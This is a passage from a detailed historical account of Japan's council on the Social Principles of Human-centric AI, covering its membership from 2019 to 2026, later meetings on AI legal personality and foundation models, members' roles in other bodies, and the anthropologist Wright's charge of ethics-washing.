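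Several others besides Kanai supported the principle of fair competition. In November, the secretariat cited news of European plans to regulate large platforms. Kitano explained the clause on national sovereignty with an example from the late twentieth century, when large grain traders bought crops cheaply by using satellite data on harvests that some African and South American countries lacked. Hori wanted to keep the clause as a discreet message to China. In February, the secretariat noted that the EU's draft had no principles on fair competition or innovation, and hoped to present both as Japan's contribution.

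Academics contributed more to the passages on vulnerable people than the members closest to such groups did. On 2 October, Nakagawa asked for help for people who struggle with information, including children and older people. Under the adopted human-centric principle, those involved in AI should make systems easy to use so that nobody becomes "information-poor" (translated). The term is Nakagawa's, although the minutes do not show when it was added to the text. Hori and Ema wrote the governance passage, which calls for attention to people whose views have little influence in society.

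The arguments of Kondo, who worked with older people, and Hatori, who spoke for doctors and patients, are harder to find in the text. The adopted privacy principle gives medical history as an example of data whose misuse can seriously affect a person. This fits Hatori's warnings, but the December draft, which Ohya had helped to write, already distinguished between more and less sensitive data. The secretariat added wording about the importance and sensitivity of data after an unnamed company argued in the consultation that a system recommending novels need not be as accurate as one predicting who will fail to repay a loan.

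### Proposals that did not survive

On 6 November, Kondo asked for a message about a peaceful world without war. Sudo pointed out that China and France openly planned military uses of AI. Ataka argued against a restriction, saying it would constrain Japan while attackers did as they liked, and suggested an international cyber defence force instead. Kondo replied that this was how men thought. Kitano said that more precise weapons might harm fewer civilians, and wanted to leave the subject to arms control talks. Sudo considered the subject important but feared including something the G20 could not agree on, and postponed the decision. The adopted text has no clause on war or military use.

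At the same meeting, Nakagawa suggested giving AI some rights. He mentioned similar ideas in the EU and gave copyright as an example of where such rights could help. After Kitano pointed out that requiring a person to make every decision in a self-driving car would be dangerous, Nakagawa suggested that AI could have responsibilities as well as rights. Ohya said the law could treat AI as a legal person, like a company, but this would not help victims unless the AI had money to pay them. Otherwise, he said, people had to be responsible, either because they chose to ride in the car or because they put it into service. Maruyama supported holding people responsible. In the adopted text, the people and organisations that develop, provide and use AI share responsibility, and AI has no rights. The text also omits Nakagawa's earlier proposal of a personal AI agent.

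Takeda wanted to make "human-centric" the overall principle, with only three others below it: leaving nobody behind, fair competition and human creativity. Sudo and Hirano liked the idea, but the secretariat preferred more specific principles and the December draft kept all seven. That month, Takeda represented Japan at a UNESCO forum on AI in Marrakesh, where he presented the three principles anyway. He also replaced "human-centered" with "human-oriented", arguing that people had damaged the environment by putting themselves at the centre. In February he told the council that the audience had responded warmly.

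## What happened to the membership after 2019, and what members and critics said

All 25 members of the study council moved to the council in February 2019. Twenty of them were still on the Cabinet Office's roster of 1 April 2023, long after the government had adopted the Social Principles.

### Who left and who joined

| Roster | Members | From 2018 | Left since the previous roster | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
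| 15 February 2019 | 25 | 25 | Nobody | Nobody |
| 24 December 2020 | 25 | 22 | Takahara, Hori, Maruyama | Tatsuya Harada, Takeshi Fukuda, Akiko Yoshise |
| 1 April 2023 | 24 | 20 | Sekiguchi, Hatori | Satoshi Kamayachi |

Most newcomers had a similar background to someone who had left. Harada was a University of Tokyo professor, like Hori, and Yoshise came from the University of Tsukuba, where Takahara had held a second post. Kamayachi sat on the Japan Medical Association's executive board, as Hatori had. Fukuda headed IBM's research laboratory in Tokyo. IBM had presented its principles as a guest in July 2018 and now had a seat. Nobody joined from a trade union or a consumer organisation. Yoshise's arrival raised the number of women to five.

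Between 2018 and 2023, the council went from six university members and eleven company members to ten and seven, if each member counts under the first post listed and Kitano again counts as a company member. The membership was largely the same, and much of the shift came from changes in members' listed affiliations. Ataka became a professor at Keio University while keeping a post at Yahoo Japan's parent company, Yamakawa was listed only under his research initiative, and Niori's manma was now a non-profit. Matsuo's entry now began with his University of Tokyo chair. Sudo and Higuchi had both moved to Chuo University, where Hirano was a dean.

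### The later meetings

The Cabinet Office published only summaries of the later meetings, which rarely identify speakers. The first, *人間中心の AI 社会原則会議（令和２年度 第１回）議事要旨* (2020), covers the meeting of 24 December 2020. Attendance had improved, with 23 of the 25 members present, including all four of the original women and Kuniyoshi, who had attended least often in 2018. Ema's online CV lists two terms on the council, 2018–2019 and from 2020, which suggests a break after the text was finished.

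At that meeting one member said the Social Principles needed a "minor change" (translated) because the ways people come into contact with AI were evolving. The member worried about a divide between people who use AI well and people who do not. The summary does not include any proposed wording or specify which principle should change. Someone also raised the old question of whether "human-centric" in the name should cover the whole ecosystem. The answer was that UNESCO already discussed people as part of the global environment, and that the council and the OECD thought the same way. Another suggestion was to redraw the government's overview of its AI work to show how far the Social Principles had contributed to each activity.

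On 24 March 2021, Nakagawa gave a presentation on the legal status of AI agents, bringing back a subject that had failed in 2018. According to the meeting summary, members set aside whether AI could be a person in the human sense and considered a status more like a company's, with self-driving cars and automated traders as the practical cases. Some wanted to treat this purely as a question of convenience, and one suggested studying how companies had first acquired legal personality.

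By September 2021, Japan had asked for the deletion of a passage in UNESCO's draft recommendation on AI ethics that advised against giving AI legal personality, but most countries disagreed. According to the summary of the 17 September meeting, a member described an American proposal under which a fully self-driving car would be a legal person and would have to hold money to pay accident victims automatically. This would meet the objection about compensating victims that Ohya raised in November 2018. One speaker had the impression that most of the foreign delegates were human rights specialists and thought they were being asked whether robots should be equal to people.

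In March 2021 a member reported that foreign experts thought the Japanese debate was becoming like the Galapagos, evolving in isolation. Japanese companies were still unsure how to deal with demands for fairness and transparency. In September a member hoped that more businesses would take part in such councils and give feedback, so that the Social Principles would become better known, but did not ask for a new text.

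Members spent much of the remaining time on the government's own use of AI, which Sudo had announced as a major theme in March 2021. On 27 December 2021 the secretariat presented a survey of the obstacles ministries faced in using AI. According to the summary, a member asked whether anything had changed, since the obstacles looked much like those of a few years earlier. Officials replied that progress was steady but slow enough to worry them. Members also wanted rules for emergencies. One recalled that after the 2011 earthquake, hospitals had been unable to transfer patients' information, which delayed treatment and put lives at risk.

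The clearest call to revisit earlier questions came at the meeting on 21 December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. According to the meeting summary, one member said that foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks, had advanced rapidly since 2021, and wanted to go back over the issues from the early years of the current AI boom. Another said that governance had to take into account that anyone could now direct a language model with written instructions and no costly training. Others mentioned the effect of image generators on creative work, and the risk to economic security if the whole world came to depend on a few models. The summary records no proposal to amend a particular principle. One member thought the European Union's comprehensive approach to regulation had come too early, and preferred to have each ministry check compliance with existing law.

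Sudo had opened the meeting by saying he expected the discussions to lead to a policy paper on Japan's basic position on AI. It is unclear whether the council finished one. In May 2023 the government launched the AI Strategy Council, which issued a provisional list of issues that month.

The last meeting with a known date was on 21 December 2022. Officials were probably preparing at least one more, because the roster of April 2023 is numbered as a reference paper. Sudo still listed himself as the council's chair in *先進的生成AIシステムとAI人材育成*, his slides for a talk on 21 March 2025, but a line in a speaker's biography is weak evidence that the council is active. It is unclear whether the council still exists in 2026.

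### Members in later bodies

Ema joined the AI Strategy Council in 2023. That June, officials presented a paper to the communications ministry's AI conference describing the Strategy Council as the new structure for discussing AI, according to *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第24回）ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第20回）合同会議 議事概要* (2023). Sudo, Hirano, Ohya, Nakagawa, Matsuo and Ema attended that meeting, and several of them had written or edited the Social Principles.

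The government set up an expert panel on AI strategy under the AI law of 2025. Five of the 16 people on the roster for its first meeting had been on the study council: Matsuo, who chaired the panel, Kitano, Ema, Naganuma and Fukuoka. Sudo was not on it, nor were Ohya and Hirano, the two law professors who had argued most about liability in 2018. The new members included the founders or heads of several technology companies and the director of Japan's AI Safety Institute. As in 2018, no trade union or consumer organisation was represented.

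An economy ministry panel on how companies should put AI principles into practice was broader in this respect. Fukuoka was a member in March 2023, and *AI 原則の実践の在り方に関する検討会 令和４年度委員名簿* (2023) also lists the heads of two consumer groups. The panel had used the Social Principles as a standard from the start. At its first meeting, on 11 May 2021, participants asked for the ministry's draft guidelines to be checked against the principles and for businesses and consumers to be able to see the results (*第1回 AI原則の実践の在り方に関する検討会 議事概要*, 2021).

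Sudo kept his other main post, as chair of the communications ministry's AI conference. Its roster for 7 August 2026 also lists Hirano as vice-chair and Kondo, Matsuo and Yamakawa among the members. *AI ネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2025) still listed Ohya, Nakagawa, Iwamoto and the representative of the Housewives' Federation, a consumer organisation, in March 2025, but all four were gone by August 2026.

Of the council's members, Ema became the most involved in international work. Her CV lists roles on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI from 2023 and a global commission on military AI from 2024.

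### What members said about the text

Sudo discussed the Social Principles in an interview for the October–November 2019 issue of *Works*, a magazine on personnel management. Asked why the text needed the term "human-centric", he said that schools train people to find the best answer to a given question, which is what AI does well. If education stayed as it was, people would lose to AI and society would become "machine-centric" (translated), and he said the term was there to reject that future. The ministries had taken the term from the G7 before the members first met, so his answer explains what he thought it meant but not how it got into the text.

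He also defended the lack of specific rules. He said the council had set out basic ideas and left the rules to those involved in each field, such as medicine or self-driving cars. In his view, principles such as privacy, security and fairness still gave them criteria that every rule had to meet. Companies generally preferred non-binding rules, according to a paper that the economy ministry gave the council in May 2021 and that Sudo reproduced in his 2022 slides *CPS/DXの展開とELSIの在り方*. They wanted guidelines on how to apply principles in daily practice, but no checklists, and urged caution about any binding law.

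Sudo told the magazine that the Japanese text had influenced the AI principles of both the OECD and the European Commission. According to the summary of the December 2020 meeting, much of the Japanese text went into the OECD's principles. The dates allow for both claims, since Japan adopted its text in March 2019, the Commission's expert group published its guidelines in April and the OECD followed in May. Sudo and Hirano had also sat on the OECD's expert group. But all three texts were being prepared at the same time, and the Japanese council had borrowed from the European draft. Some Japanese influence on the OECD is still likely, but the people claiming it had mostly worked on the Japanese text, and none identified a passage that the OECD took from it.

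In 2021, a member of the council gave a more sceptical account to the anthropologist James Wright, who published it anonymously in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023). The member said the council had built its principles by comparing and combining existing international ones, while trying to keep the result acceptable to both the United States and China. When Wright asked whether any of it was specific to Japan, the member recalled a debate about a principle based on Article 9 of the constitution, which renounces war. The principle would have prohibited the military development or use of AI, but most of the other members hesitated because it was "really scary to write that kind of thing" in an official document.

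The November 2018 minutes support the main point, since Kondo's request for a message about peace drew objections and the text never included one. The minutes show less evidence of fear, because the recorded objections were strategic and practical. The member may have been describing an unspoken mood at the meeting, or conversations outside it.

Nakagawa's slides of 5 March 2019, *人工知能技術開発の現時点における倫理的問題の諸相*, cover two subjects the council had discussed, though he did not comment on its work in them. Crediting Ohya, he again criticised the Japanese translation of "accountability", and wrote that the word has more to do with who will take responsibility than with a duty to explain. Because explanations that people can understand are so hard to produce, he suggested earning their trust in other ways, such as showing how a system had handled many similar cases and providing insurance. He also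 considered military use of AI unavoidable, since the technology spreads so easily over the internet, and said that researchers needed to think carefully about work with both civilian and military uses.

On 27 September 2022, Ema told a public meeting of the Japan Deep Learning Association that attention had shifted from writing principles to putting them into practice. According to the association's report, *「AIガバナンスとその評価」研究会（第Ⅲ期）第1回 開催報告* (2022), Ema cited a passage in the Social Principles requiring the issues and aims to be updated as society and technology change. The passage comes from the part on governance, which Ema had drafted with Hori. The members made little use of this provision in the later meetings.

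### The charge of ethics-washing

Wright used the interview in a wider critique of Japanese policy on AI ethics between 2014 and 2023. Wright argued that Japan was "ethics-washing" on a national scale, meaning that it adopted ethical principles to appear responsible while putting off regulation or real change. Wright relied mainly on official documents, along with three interviews of about an hour each.

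According to Wright, Japanese officials treat ethics as something to add once the technology exists, so that the public will accept it. They also use principles to gain international standing, and care more about having led the debate than about changing how companies behave. They place both the risks and the benefits of AI in an imagined future, which makes present discrimination easier to ignore. Wright traces this to 2014, when the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence put a robot maid that looked like a young woman on the cover of its journal. The protests led the society to set up an ethics committee, but its 2017 guidelines did not mention sexism.

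Wright devoted one sentence of the argument to the council's make-up. It quoted a 2019 blog post by Ema, which said that women made up 13.8 per cent of those who created the Social Principles, and contrasted this with the text's promise of a society without gender barriers. The roster lists four women out of 25, or 16 per cent. Ema's figure would fit four out of 29, so it may include people who were not appointed members, but the contrast holds with either figure. Wright's criticism of the membership would have been stronger if Wright had also mentioned the absence of trade unions, consumer organisations and disability groups.

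The 2018 minutes support the charge about international standing better than Wright's documents do, since Ohya and Takeda said openly that a text in general language should also serve Japan's interests. Wright was less accurate in describing the Social Principles as essentially a merger of two sets of guidelines from the communications ministry, because neither set had a principle on education, fair competition or innovation. Wright also objected that an AI-Ready society adapts people to AI when it should adapt AI to people. Ema had raised a similar objection in September 2018.

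None of the members' statements described here is a direct reply to Wright, but some members shared parts of the criticism. Ema co-wrote a 2021 article that Wright relied on for the point that Japan adds ethics too late. At the December 2020 meeting, someone had already suggested that Japan learn from the European idea that developers should build ethical and social concerns into research itself. Wright also knew some of the members, having done the research on a project whose team included Nakagawa and Ohya.

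Sudo's March 2025 slides come closest to addressing the council's membership, although they concern AI governance in general. They list the groups that should take part in debates about advanced AI, including representatives of workers and civil society. The council he chaired in 2018 did not include all of these groups.

Another 2023 study, M. Maruyama's *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision*, applied quantitative text analysis to the minutes of the council's eight meetings to trace which topics came up when. Maruyama, who is not the council member Hiroshi Maruyama, did not set out to criticize the council.

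### The text in 2026

In 2026 the non-binding Social Principles appear to matter mainly as a source for later guidance. In *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, economy ministry official Iino (2024) placed them among the forerunners of the guidelines for AI businesses that two ministries issued in April 2024. It is unclear whether they have any formal role under the AI law of 2025.
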